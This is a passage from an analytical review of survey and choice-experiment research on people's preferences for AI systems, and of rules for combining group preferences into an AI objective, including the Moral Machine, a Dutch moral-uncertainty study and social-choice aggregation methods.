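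Nationality and setting explained less than the classes did. Letting the weights vary by country and by medical, financial or educational setting raised rho-squared only to 0.046, even though that model used more parameters than the four-class model. Some differences were still sizeable. Privacy came fifth among Chinese participants, behind fairness, transparency, responsibility and trust. Avoiding harm mattered more in the medical setting, and fairness came first for bank loans. Age, sex, attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict which class someone belonged to.

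The researchers also tried a mixed logit, which fitted worse than the one-class logit, and they put it aside. A properly estimated mixed logit cannot fit worse, because it includes the one-class logit as the special case in which everyone has the same weights. The result is better read as a failed estimation than as evidence against continuous variation in people's weights.

None of these weights could be used directly in an objective. The objective for a lender's software has to specify how many more defaults to accept in return for more equal approval rates, and a preference for systems "designed to be fair" does not provide that number.

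### Accuracy, explanation and oversight in health care

Health researchers have run many choice experiments on AI products, and their main findings appear to conflict. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. In each of 12 tasks, participants chose one of three AI systems for hospitals or answered "None of these". The systems varied in six attributes drawn from focus groups.

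Who had final responsibility for the decision mattered most, with 46.8% of the total importance, followed by whether the system could explain its decisions (27.3%), whether anyone had tested it for discrimination (14.8%), and its performance (6.6%). Moving from no explanation to one as good as a physician's added 1.94 to a system's utility, while moving from decisions as good as a physician's to significantly better ones added 0.59.

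By contrast, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), found that effectiveness usually mattered most. They reviewed 27 studies, including the Danish one, and effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 combinations of disease and AI use they compared. The main exception was decision-support software, where usability features, such as response time and interaction, ranked first in four of seven cases.

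The likely explanation is the range of performance on offer. An attribute's importance depends on the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, so researchers can raise or lower that importance by choosing the levels. The Danish survey included no system that did worse than a physician, because Ploug and colleagues expected hospitals to adopt only systems at least that good. They accept that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. In a Chinese experiment that Zhang and colleagues discuss, accuracy was almost bound to look important, because it ran from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis ran only from zero to 30 minutes. The results suggest that people insist on competence, but that once a system is as good as a doctor, they care more about who answers for its decisions than about further gains in performance.

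*Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 533 people, representative of the Australian population, compared AI systems for planning cancer treatment. The systems differed in accuracy, autonomy, cost to the patient, waiting time for treatment and data handling. Respondents preferred accurate systems that shortened delays, and favored systems that assist a clinician over fully autonomous ones. Zhang and colleagues estimated that respondents would pay about US$79 for an assistive system instead of an autonomous one, but only about US$2 for the feature they valued least, which concerned the use of their data.

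The $2 figure is an average, and there is probably a minority with strong views that it doesn't show. A latent class model found four groups that differed in how they traded cost and speed against ethical concerns. Some respondents prioritized systems that ask for consent before using their data. A hospital that relied on the average would conclude that its patients place almost no value on consent.

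Professionals may weigh these matters differently from the public. *Valuing Digital Health* (Lewandowska, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Australian experiment, also surveyed 82 people who plan and deliver radiotherapy and fitted a two-class model to their answers. According to the review's summary, they valued keeping accuracy at its current level as much as saving 111 minutes, and having an assistive system instead of an autonomous one as much as saving 32 minutes.

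The review also shows that the underlying studies are uneven. Researchers tested for differences in preference in 20 of the 28 experiments and used latent classes in ten. They examined scale in only one, so most did not check whether some of their groups differed mainly in how consistently people chose. Researchers also asked many questions about features that turned out to matter little. Usability accounted for 60 of the 163 attributes, and the most common usability attribute, the format in which the system presents information, ranked last in nine of the 30 comparisons.

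Zhang and colleagues scored each study against a 26-item reporting checklist. The average score was 84%, with a range of 50% to 100%. Only 10 of the 27 studies stated which effects their design could identify, 14 reported how they randomized the survey, and 15 reported how well their model performed. Without performance figures, readers can't tell a model that predicts most choices from one that, like Carroll's one-class logit, is barely more accurate than a coin flip.

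### Rules for AI

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposed rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

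Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps in favour of governments over firms and international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Safety led in every country, most clearly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, although the Chinese result could be due to chance. Views on who should be in charge varied more between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two.

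Lundgren and Tallberg compared predefined groups and did not estimate latent classes, so the average preference for safety could still hide two groups with strong opposing preferences. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety more, while those with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured it less. Left–right ideology made no difference to these choices.

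An AI system could not maximize "safety over innovation" as these respondents understood it, because the phrase describes a government's priorities, not the consequences of a particular action. The study is more relevant to who should have authority over objectives, but even on that question, opinion differs enough between countries that a developer could not cite a single public view.

### What a car should do

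The best-known survey about AI decisions is the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to kill someone and asked whom the car should spare. Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

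"The Moral Machine Experiment" grouped countries by their average answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster was mostly Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Some critics object to asking people to rank lives by traits such as age and sex.

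The Moral Machine's clusters are groups of countries, whereas latent classes are groups of people. Average preferences in Japan and Brazil can differ widely even if both countries contain the same few types of people in different proportions. A carmaker that set one objective per cluster would still override the preferences of many people in every country.

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) turned people's choices into an objective for an automated vehicle. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. In each of 24 scenarios, participants chose one of two actions by the vehicle, or neither. The actions varied in physical harm, psychological harm, how responsible the victim was for the danger, the victim's age, whether the vehicle broke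 the law, and environmental damage.

The resulting "ethical goal function" first sorts each action by physical harm, with no harm or minor injury in one group and serious injury or death in the other. If the two actions fall into different groups, the vehicle takes the less harmful one. If they fall into the same group, it adds up the utility weights, which differ for serious and minor harm, and takes the action with the higher total. For example, participants were much more reluctant to harm someone who wasn't responsible for the danger when lives were at stake (a weight of −1.90) than when the harm was minor (−0.72).

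The main experiment did not establish the priority for avoiding serious physical harm. Gros and colleagues never set a serious injury against a minor one, because they expected physical harm to outweigh everything else, as it had in a pilot study. They may well be right, but the experiment cannot show how much lawbreaking or environmental damage people would accept to spare someone a serious injury, an amount the function treats as unlimited.

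The function also has a single set of weights for everyone, so it cannot represent the disagreement among participants. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Gros and colleagues chose a one-class logit because richer models need larger samples, and the study had 87 participants. They present the result as a proof of concept, and it does show that a few thousand answers are enough to produce a working formula.

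### What a chatbot should put first

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, put the same questions to people and language models. They recruited 1,789 American adults and analysed the responses of 1,649. Each of the ten scenarios set two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with few savings has had a bad day at work and wants a letter of resignation, effective immediately. The autonomy option is to write the letter, while the helpfulness option is to go through the user's savings, health insurance and job prospects first.

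Participants answered each scenario twice, with the options reversed the second time. A pair counted only if the person answered it the same way both times, and a value's weight was its share of those pairs. Safety came first for 33% of participants, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. Those who put equity first did so by the widest margin.

The researchers then gave the scenarios to 27 language models from six families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Grok and DeepSeek. Each model saw 21 wordings of every scenario in both orders, for 420 trials per model, and 23 models answered consistently enough to be included in the results. Nine of them ranked safety first, seven honesty and seven equity. None ranked autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the human participants did. In a scenario about satire, 74% of people chose the autonomy option, while most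 models chose against it.

In five of the six model families, the newest model tested gave autonomy less weight than the oldest. The share of autonomy choices fell by an average of 22 percentage points in low-stakes scenarios but barely changed in high-stakes ones. Each share is based on about 40 answers or fewer, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

To judge how well the models serve people, Mitic and colleagues multiply a person's weight on each value by a model's weight on it and add up the five products. A person's *regret* is the difference between the highest possible score and the score of the best model on offer. They prove a lower limit:

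regret ≥ (1 − β) × m

where β is the largest weight that any available model gives to the person's first value, and m is the margin by which the person prefers that value to their second. For people who put autonomy first, β is 0.161 and the average margin is 0.154, so their average regret is at least 0.13. For people who put safety first, the limit is 0.05.

The "coverage trilemma" concerns a developer with three aims: to offer few models, to give each user the best-fitting one, and to leave no group with much more regret than another. Suppose the developer offers only a model devoted to honesty and a model devoted to autonomy. The 42% of people who put one of these values first have no regret, and the others have some. The developer can narrow the gap by building more models or by giving some people a worse match than the best available. If no small enough set of models brings the gap within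 the developer's tolerance, the three aims are incompatible. Stated this way, the theorem is close to a definition. A more informative result is that with up to three models, each devoted to a single value, the measured average regret of the worst-served group never fell below 0.09.

Some of the numbers depend heavily on the method. Each value appears in only four of the ten pairs, so a model that answers every pair consistently cannot score above 40% on any value. The questionnaire therefore almost guarantees the finding that no model gives any value more than half its weight. The same ceiling affects the claim that two imaginary models, one devoted entirely to honesty and the other to autonomy, would cut average regret by 47% compared with all 23 real ones, because each imaginary model has a weight of 100% that no consistent model could obtain from this questionnaire. Mitic and colleagues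 note that the 47% also depends on their formula for welfare. Under that formula, the best model for someone who only slightly prefers honesty to safety is one that ignores safety altogether, which few people would want.

The study also uses only one scenario for each pair of values, so its comparison of helpfulness with autonomy depends entirely on the resignation letter. A reader could fairly call the helpful answer in that scenario paternalistic, and other scenarios might give other rankings. The study's most useful result is that no model puts autonomy first. This result does not depend on the welfare formula or the ceiling, and it comes from asking people and models the same questions.

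### Samples, missing attributes and changing minds

An objective that weights each class by its share needs shares that are accurate for the people the system will affect, and few of these surveys can provide them. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, two thirds of the Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans, and the Chinese participants came from a different recruitment platform. Some of the differences between countries may therefore come from differences in the samples. The experiment's estimates also imply that the disengaged class contains about 64% of the Chinese participants and 35% of the Australians, so the overall figure of 47% depends on how many people the researchers recruited in each country and does not represent any actual population.

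Mitic and colleagues included at least 100 participants at each of five points on the political spectrum, which guarantees a range of views but not a representative sample. The Moral Machine's participants were self-selected. The Danish and seven-country surveys had more representative samples, matched to the adult population on traits such as age, sex and education. People who join survey panels may still differ from other adults in ways that no quota covers, such as how comfortable they are with technology.

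Researchers can also leave out attributes that matter, a problem that even a perfect sample would not solve. Only 19% of the Dutch participants thought the six attributes fully captured what a vehicle should consider. Gros and colleagues had dropped several candidates from an earlier list, including delay and damage to the vehicle. An objective gives zero weight to anything it omits, so a vehicle that followed theirs would accept any delay to avoid a minor breach of traffic law.

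Respondents may also make their own assumptions about details a survey leaves out. Carroll's systems had no stated price or accuracy. If some participants assumed that a more transparent system would make more mistakes, the weight on transparency includes a penalty for those assumed mistakes, and the researchers could not separate that penalty from the value participants place on transparency itself.

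Preferences can also change over time, and none of these studies surveyed the same people again months later. Answers may be unstable even within a single session. Mitic and colleagues' participants took about 14 minutes, and they reversed their answer on about one pair in five when the options swapped positions. They spent longer on those pairs, which suggests indifference more than carelessness. Several of the Dutch participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again.

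There is little evidence on how preferences change over longer periods. In one of the Chinese studies in the health care review, the amount respondents would pay for a diagnosis one minute sooner fell from about 9 US cents in 2017 to 1 cent in 2020. The pandemic began between those dates, so such a large fall may be unusual. Lundgren and Tallberg expect views on regulation to shift as people experience AI's effects, because those views depend heavily on how risky AI seems. Ploug and colleagues note that most respondents to their survey on AI in hospitals had probably never knowingly encountered medical AI, so their answers may reflect a general attitude to new technology. Gros and colleagues propose repeating the survey and updating the vehicle's weights as opinion changes. Someone would still have to decide how quickly the weights should follow public opinion, and whether a sudden swing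 after a widely reported crash should count.

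## A simulated policy-maker built from Dutch commuters' choices

Most of the surveys in the previous section stop at a set of weights. In *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021), Martinho and colleagues also built an AI decision rule from latent classes. They imagined a society in which AI systems make policy choices. One system scores policies with the weights of a one-class logit, and the other combines three latent classes by class share. In the abstract of their 2020 talk at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, they describe the one-class system as morally certain and the three-class system as morally uncertain, and they treat cases where the two disagree as a sign that moral uncertainty matters.

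### Ninety-nine commuters and sixteen policies

The data came from an earlier experiment, which Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues describe in *Taboo trade-off aversion* (2018). In February 2017 they recruited 99 Dutch people who drove to work at least three times a week. Each person considered 16 versions of a large national transport scheme and either supported or opposed each one. The schemes varied in four attributes, each of which could go up or down:

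- vehicle tax, by €300 a year for every car owner
- travel time, by 20 minutes per working day for every car commuter
- serious traffic injuries, by 100 a year nationwide
- traffic deaths, by 5 a year nationwide

Two directions for each of four attributes make 16 combinations, so every respondent saw every possible scheme, and the experiment produced 1,584 answers.

Chorus and colleagues tested whether people object to trading lives for money or time, beyond the weight they give to each. They added a penalty to the logit for any scheme that cut tax or travel time while increasing deaths or injuries, as nine of the 16 did. The estimated penalty was 0.44, somewhat less than the 0.57 for an extra 20 minutes of driving, but its standard error was 0.23 and including it barely improved the fit. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues have since applied a model of this kind to health decisions in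 *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (2025).

Martinho and colleagues left the penalty out, so their AI systems add up gains and losses. Neither system can represent the view that some trade-offs are wrong however large the gain. This is a notable omission for a moral decision rule, although these data offer weak evidence for the penalty.

### Three kinds of commuter

Martinho and colleagues settled on three classes, which is a lot to estimate from 99 people. The table gives each class's weights. A policy that increases an attribute gets the weight shown, and one that reduces it gets the same weight with the opposite sign.

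| Class | Share | Tax | Travel time | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | −2.56 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Want-it-all | 65% | −0.97 | −0.33 | −1.92 | −1.41 |
| Efficient | 22% | −1.02 | −1.72 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| One-class logit | 100% | −0.98 | −0.52 | −1.11 | −0.79 |

If the weights apply proportionally to smaller changes, the financially driven class would accept about €13 a year in extra tax on every car owner to prevent one death a year. The efficient class would accept about €21 and the want-it-all class about €87. The efficient class would pay €25 a year for one minute less driving each working day, the want-it-all class €5 and the financially driven class 70 cents. These ratios differ too much for the classes to have the same preferences and differ only in how consistently they answered.

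### Borrowing a rule from moral philosophy

The decision rule comes from philosophical work on *moral uncertainty*, which van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, defines as uncertainty about which moral theory is right. Someone in this position has a *credence*, or degree of belief, in each theory. Each theory also says how good or bad an act would be, which philosophers call the act's *choiceworthiness*. The best-known proposal is to multiply each theory's verdict by the credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total:

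expected choiceworthiness of act a = Σ credence in theory t × choiceworthiness of a under t, summed over all theories

Suppose someone is 80% confident that eating meat is harmless, in which case a meal has a value of 1, and 20% confident that it is seriously wrong, in which case the meal has a value of −10. The expected choiceworthiness of the meal is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. Skipping it scores zero, so this person should skip it even though they think eating meat is probably harmless.

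Martinho and colleagues kept the formula but changed its inputs. Latent classes replace the moral theories, a class's utility for a policy replaces choiceworthiness, and the class share replaces credence. An AI system can then calculate everything it needs from survey answers.

The formula requires the theories' verdicts to be on a common scale, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that it is often unclear how to create one. Latent class models do not solve this problem, because scale affects the size of each class's weights. The want-it-all class contains 65% of people but supplies 70% of the total weight in the combined score, because its weights add up to more than those of any other class. It is impossible to tell from the data whether its members care more or just answer more consistently.

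A small group could distort the score much more than this. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a firefighting robot with a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a theory of strict duties. The robot's two options score −1 and −2 under the utilitarian theory, and −10,000 and −1,000 under the duty theory. Their expected values are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot takes the second option, even though it is worse under the utilitarian theory. Latent classes could cause a similar problem. If members of a small class rejected every policy that raised deaths and supported every policy that lowered them, their estimated weight on deaths would grow without limit, and that class would determine the combined score whenever deaths were at stake. None of the Dutch classes has weights nearly that extreme.

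### Two opposite policies

Policy 7 in the experiment raises tax and lengthens journeys but reduces injuries and deaths. Policy 3 does the reverse on all four attributes. For the financially driven class, policy 7 scores

−2.56 − 0.12 + 0.21 + 0.56 = −1.91

The same sum gives +2.04 for the want-it-all class and −1.64 for the efficient class. Weighting by class share gives

0.14 × (−1.91) + 0.65 × 2.04 + 0.22 × (−1.64) = +0.70

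Policy 3 has the same scores with the signs reversed, so its total is −0.70 and the three-class system chooses policy 7. The one-class system also chooses policy 7, by +0.40 to −0.40. These figures leave out a constant that Martinho and colleagues added to every policy's score, although it belongs to the option of opposing the policy. The constant is the same for all policies, so it does not affect which one scores highest.

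The survey respondents also favored policy 7 over policy 3, with 44% supporting policy 7 and 29% supporting policy 3. However, most respondents opposed each policy, and a system that has to pick one of the two cannot take that into account.

Two of the three classes prefer policy 3, but the system chooses policy 7 because those two classes contain only about 35% of people. If the want-it-all class shrank and the other two grew in proportion, the system would switch to policy 3 once the want-it-all share fell below 46%. With a share between 46% and 50%, the system would still choose policy 7 even though most people belonged to classes that preferred policy 3, so the rule is not a majority vote.

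### Why the two systems nearly always agree

The two systems rank all 16 policies in the same order once one corrects a misplaced minus sign in the published score for policy 13. Martinho and colleagues also compared the systems on 5,000 random pairs of policies and found disagreement on 85 of them (1.7%).

The effect is so small because each class's utility is a weighted sum of attribute levels, and the rule then takes a weighted sum of those utilities. Averaging the classes' scores for a policy therefore gives the same result as averaging their weights first and scoring the policy once. Although the three-class system is called morally uncertain, this averaging removes the disagreement between classes before the system chooses. It behaves exactly like a system with one set of weights: −1.20 for tax, −0.60 for time, −1.43 for injuries and −1.07 for deaths.

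These averages are all between 1.15 and 1.35 times the one-class weights in the table. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes no decision, so the systems can differ only because these multiples are slightly unequal. If the two sets of weights are treated as vectors, with one dimension for each attribute, the angle between them is 2.5 degrees. If the differences between paired policies are equally likely to point in any direction, the two systems should disagree on 2.5 / 180, or about 1.4%, of pairs, which is close to what the simulation found.

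Martinho and colleagues present three of the 85 disagreements as examples. The two systems' weights are so similar that all 85 must have been near-ties for both. A near-tie can still matter to the people affected. Suppose, as an invented example, that two policies are identical except that one prevents three more deaths a year and adds 20 minutes to each working day's driving. The one-class system scores the difference at −0.04 and rejects the safer policy. The three-class system gives slightly more weight to deaths relative to time, so it scores the difference at +0.04 and accepts the safer policy. By class, the difference scores +0.22 for the financially driven, +0.52 for the want-it-all and −1.50 for the efficient. The one-class system would therefore reject a policy favoured by classes containing 78% of the population, and the three-class system would impose a large loss on most of the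 rest.

The choice of model may matter more often in practice than the 1.7% found for random pairs. Many random pairs contain one policy that is clearly better, and governments rarely need help with those. The options that reach a minister are more likely to be close in merit.

The size of the effect also depends on the population. In the Dutch data, the want-it-all class dominates. The 16 policies form eight pairs of exact opposites, and the three-class system's choice matches that of the want-it-all class in all eight pairs, the financially driven class in six and the efficient class in five. The one-class model mostly reflects the same large group, so its choices can differ little from the three-class system's.

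Larger disagreements are possible when no group is so dominant. In the invented city with self-driving buses, the class averages favoured speed once the minority answered twice as consistently as the majority, so a system built on the classes would run the faster bus. A one-class logit still favours the safer bus, because that bus gets about 54% of choices. This disagreement does not show that the class-based system is better, since it switched to the faster bus only because the minority answered more consistently. The Dutch study shows that the method works from start to finish, but one small data set gives little idea of how often the method would change decisions elsewhere.

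### Is a class share a credence?

The method's central step is replacing credence with class share, which is also the easiest step to question. A view held by 65% of commuters does not necessarily have a 65% chance of being right.

Martinho and colleagues also defend the step on theoretical grounds. They argue that a small set of classes can express a society's moral disagreement, and that an AI system acting for that society can treat the disagreement as its own uncertainty. The argument has some merit, since a system with no better way to find out which view is right should perhaps be no more certain than the public it serves.

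Later researchers have defined credence in similar ways. Szabo and colleagues define it as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) treats it as a stand-in for the proportion of people who endorse a theory, and cites the Dutch study among attempts to combine the values of different groups. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) also cites the Dutch study.

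But shares and credences respond to different things. If many people with expensive commutes moved to the Netherlands, the share of the efficient class might rise without anyone learning anything about whether time matters more than lives. A convincing new argument should change a careful thinker's credences immediately, even if no one else has heard it.

Even if popular support is evidence of moral truth, that does not make a class's share equal to the credence in its view. Suppose exactly one of two views is right, each seems equally likely at first, and each of 99 people independently has a 60% chance of holding the right one. If 64 people hold one view and 35 the other, the odds in favour of the more popular view are (0.6 / 0.4)²⁹, or more than 100,000 to 1. The credence in that view would be almost 100%, although its share is only about 65%. If people's errors are correlated, as moral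 errors surely are, the credence would be lower, but there is no reason for it to equal the class share.

A class share is a probability when a system serves one person at a time and does not know that person's class. A navigation app choosing a route for a new user is in this position. A randomly chosen commuter has a 65% chance of belonging to the want-it-all class, and maximizing expected utility is standard decision theory in such a case. A national transport policy, by contrast, affects all the classes at once, so the system is not trying to guess the preferences of a single unknown person.

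The classes are also not moral theories. The tax applied to "each car owner including yourself", so a respondent who opposed it may have thought it unjust or may just not have wanted to pay. Chorus and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot strictly rule out selfish concern about road accidents. The combined score mixes people's moral views with their interests, and the theory of moral uncertainty does not justify weighting interests by credence.

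Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, started from named principles instead. For each of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine, they measured how often the person's choices fitted six principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting pedestrians who cross legally. They averaged these scores into credences for a simulated parliament of 100 delegates. Using named principles makes the moral content explicit, but someone has to choose the principles in advance. Kuilman and colleagues left out virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, because it is hard to turn into a formula. They concluded that forming good credences is a more pressing problem than choosing a voting rule.

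Even if shares were acceptable as credences, they might not hold in new situations. Szabo and Modgil argue that a system should trust a theory less where it cannot apply the theory reliably. In their example, 60% of people favour a utilitarian theory and 40% a theory of duties, and a firefighting robot must choose between saving one person and saving a stock of insulin. The robot has too little time to predict the insulin's long-term benefits, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for that option. After rescaling, the credences are 13% for the utilitarian theory and 87% for the theory of duties.

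This correction has a drawback, because credences that vary from option to option can override a ranking that every theory shares. Szabo and Modgil give an example in which two options score 1 and 0 under one theory and 4 and 3 under another, so the first option ranks higher under both. If the credences in the two theories are 60% and 40% for the first option but 13% and 87% for the second, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, and the second option wins. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, and do not consider it necessarily a flaw. A public authority would still struggle to justify choosing an option that ranked lower under every theory it consulted.

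Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that combining different people's views cannot replace weighing moral theories by how likely each is to be right. Designers who combine people's views still have to make moral decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use, and a learned model can hide these decisions.

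The objection to the word "credence" is correct, but a designer could keep the decision rule without it. Szabo and colleagues point out that the same formula is known in the study of collective choice as weighted utilitarianism. The designer could drop the talk of uncertainty and say openly that the system maximizes the sum of everyone's estimated utility. That position has a long history and serious defenders, but the designer would have to defend the assumption that utilities estimated for different classes can be added together, and to justify imposing losses on one class whenever the others gain more in total.

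## Rules for combining groups, and what has been proved about them

The decision rule in the Dutch study weights each class's utility by its share of the population and adds the results. Other rules combine the same estimates differently, and some protect a class that would lose out under this weighted sum. In the formulas below, V(a, c) is the utility of option a for class c, and s(c) is the class's population share.

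### The main rules

The *share-weighted average* picks the option with the highest value of

Σ s(c) × V(a, c), summed over all classes c

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for weighted sums in 1955. Suppose each person ranks gambles by expected utility, society does the same, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem to justify starting from weighted sums when setting an AI system's objective.

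The theorem does not fix the weights, and one of its premises is disputed. Suppose two patients would benefit equally from the only available kidney. A weighted sum with equal weights gives no reason to toss a coin rather than just give the kidney to one of them, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. The average is most attractive when utilities are on a common scale and the system makes many decisions, so that a class that loses today will probably gain later.

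A *majority vote by class* ranks option A above option B if the classes that prefer A contain more than half of the population. It needs only each class's order of preference, so it suits decisions where nobody can tell how strongly one class feels compared with another. However, it gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one, and with three or more options it can produce a cycle. If three equally large classes rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

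The *Borda count*, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century, avoids such circles by giving every option a score:

Σ s(c) × (number of other options that class c ranks below a)

It favours options that most people find acceptable. It works best when the list of options is fixed, because an option's score depends on what else is on the list.

*Max-min* picks the option whose worst-off class has the highest utility (the highest min V(a, c) over all classes c). John Rawls defended a principle of this kind. He and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they did not know their position in society, but they reached different answers. Max-min makes most sense when a bad outcome would be disastrous for a class and no gain elsewhere could make up for it. It ignores class shares, so a class with 1% of the population can decide the outcome.

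*Smallest worst regret*, or minimax regret, compares what each class gets with the best it could have had:

regret(a, c) = max V(b, c) over all options b − V(a, c)

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It suits cases where one class does badly whichever option is chosen. Max-min would then rank the options only by how that class fares, even if the decision hardly affects it.

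The *Nash product* multiplies utilities instead of adding them:

Π u(a, c)^s(c), multiplied over all classes c

Here u is a class's gain over a fallback outcome, and must be positive. The product is small if any sizeable class gains very little, so the rule favours balanced gains. The rule works best when there is an obvious fallback, such as no agreement, that every class can improve on.

The average, the Nash product and max-min belong to one family of rules. For positive utilities, each rule ranks options by Σ s(c) × u(a, c)^(1−t) / (1−t), where t measures aversion to inequality. At t = 0 this is the average. As t approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of the Nash product, and as t grows without limit, it approaches that of max-min.

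*Intuitions of Compromise* reports an experiment on which of these rules people find most reasonable. In one scenario, one proposal saves three equally large groups $1, $101 and $101 on medical visits, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153) and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). Given three options on which the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers picked the Nash option (the one with the largest product) 54% of the time and the one with the largest sum 17% of the time. With charts, participants picked the Nash option 67% to 76% of the time, even when the chart displayed each proposal's sum as an area. They also preferred the Nash product to max-min.

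The results with charts are more reliable, because when both rules agreed on the better option, participants without charts picked it only 42% of the time. The wording of the question may also have influenced the result, since asking for the "best compromise" suggests a balanced outcome. The sum and the product disagreed in 17% of about a million randomly generated scenarios, but in only 1.5% of about 99,000 cases from a collection of moral dilemmas and 0.7% of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine. The choice between them therefore matters much more for some decisions than for others.

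The last possibility is to give each class its own system instead of aggregating. Each system picks the option with the highest V(a, c) for its class. This is best where one person's outcome does not affect anyone else, as with many uses of a chatbot. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use a set of reward models trained for different groups. The system can show several answers, let users choose the version that suits them, or pick a version at random for each request. They also warn that fitting a system closely to each user may reinforce the user's existing views.

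### Policies 3 and 7 under each rule

In the Dutch data, policy 7 raises tax and travel time but reduces injuries and deaths, and policy 3 does the reverse. Martinho and colleagues applied only the average. The table contains new calculations from the weights they published. The second column uses those weights as they stand, without the class constants. The third divides each class's weights by the sum of their absolute values, so that every class has the same total weight. Each cell gives the winning policy, with its score first. For the vote, the score is the share of people in the classes that prefer the policy.

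| Rule | Original weights | Rescaled weights | What else can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-weighted average | 7 (0.70 against −0.70) | 7 (0.11 against −0.11) | Scale |
| Majority vote by class | 7 (65% against 35%) | 7 (65% against 35%) | Neither scale nor zero point |
| Borda count | 7 (9.5 against 5.6) | 7 (9.5 against 5.6) | List of options |
| Max-min | 7 (−1.91 against −2.04) | 3 (−0.44 against −0.55) | Scale and zero point |
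| Smallest worst regret | 7 (3.82 against 4.07) | 3 (0.88 against 1.11) | Scale and list of options |
| Nash product | 7 (4.3 against 3.4) | 7 (1.00 against 0.79) | Zero point |

The Borda count uses all 16 policies in the experiment. The Nash product measures gains relative to policy 5, which is the worst of the 16 for every class. The regrets are calculated as if policies 3 and 7 were the only options.

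With the original weights, the worst-off class under policy 7 is the financially driven one, at −1.91, and the worst-off class under policy 3 is the want-it-all one, at −2.04. Max-min therefore narrowly favours policy 7. After rescaling, the same two classes are at −0.55 and −0.44, and max-min favours policy 3. Rescaling leaves each class's trade-offs and order of preference unchanged. It changes only how a unit of utility in one class compares with a unit in another, which cannot be inferred from choices alone.

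A designer who uses the original weights is in effect assuming that all classes answered equally consistently, so that larger weights reflect stronger feelings. Rescaling the weights means assuming instead that every class cares equally about the four attributes taken together. A designer can defend either assumption but should state which one the system uses.

The average also depends on such comparisons, although this particular rescaling does not change which policy it selects. It would select policy 3 instead if the want-it-all class's weights shrank to less than about 47% of their estimated size. That correction would be right if members of this class felt no more strongly than other people but had answered a little more than twice as consistently.

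The result also depends on class shares. If every class had equal weight, the average, the vote, the Borda count and the Nash product would all switch to policy 3, though the Borda count would do so by only 23 points to 22. Equal weights are hard to defend, however, because analysts choose the number of classes, and splitting the largest class in two would increase its members' combined weight.

If the Netherlands could apply a different policy to each class, the share-weighted average utility would rise from 0.70 to 1.95. But a country cannot have both more and fewer traffic deaths, so it needs a rule for choosing one policy for all classes.

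### Why an unknown zero point favours weighted sums

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved a theorem that supports using the average rather than max-min or the Nash product. They consider a population with several types of people, each with its own utilities. Many sets of utilities are consistent with the same choices. Under some conditions, weighted sums are the only aggregation rules that rank the options the same way for all of those sets.

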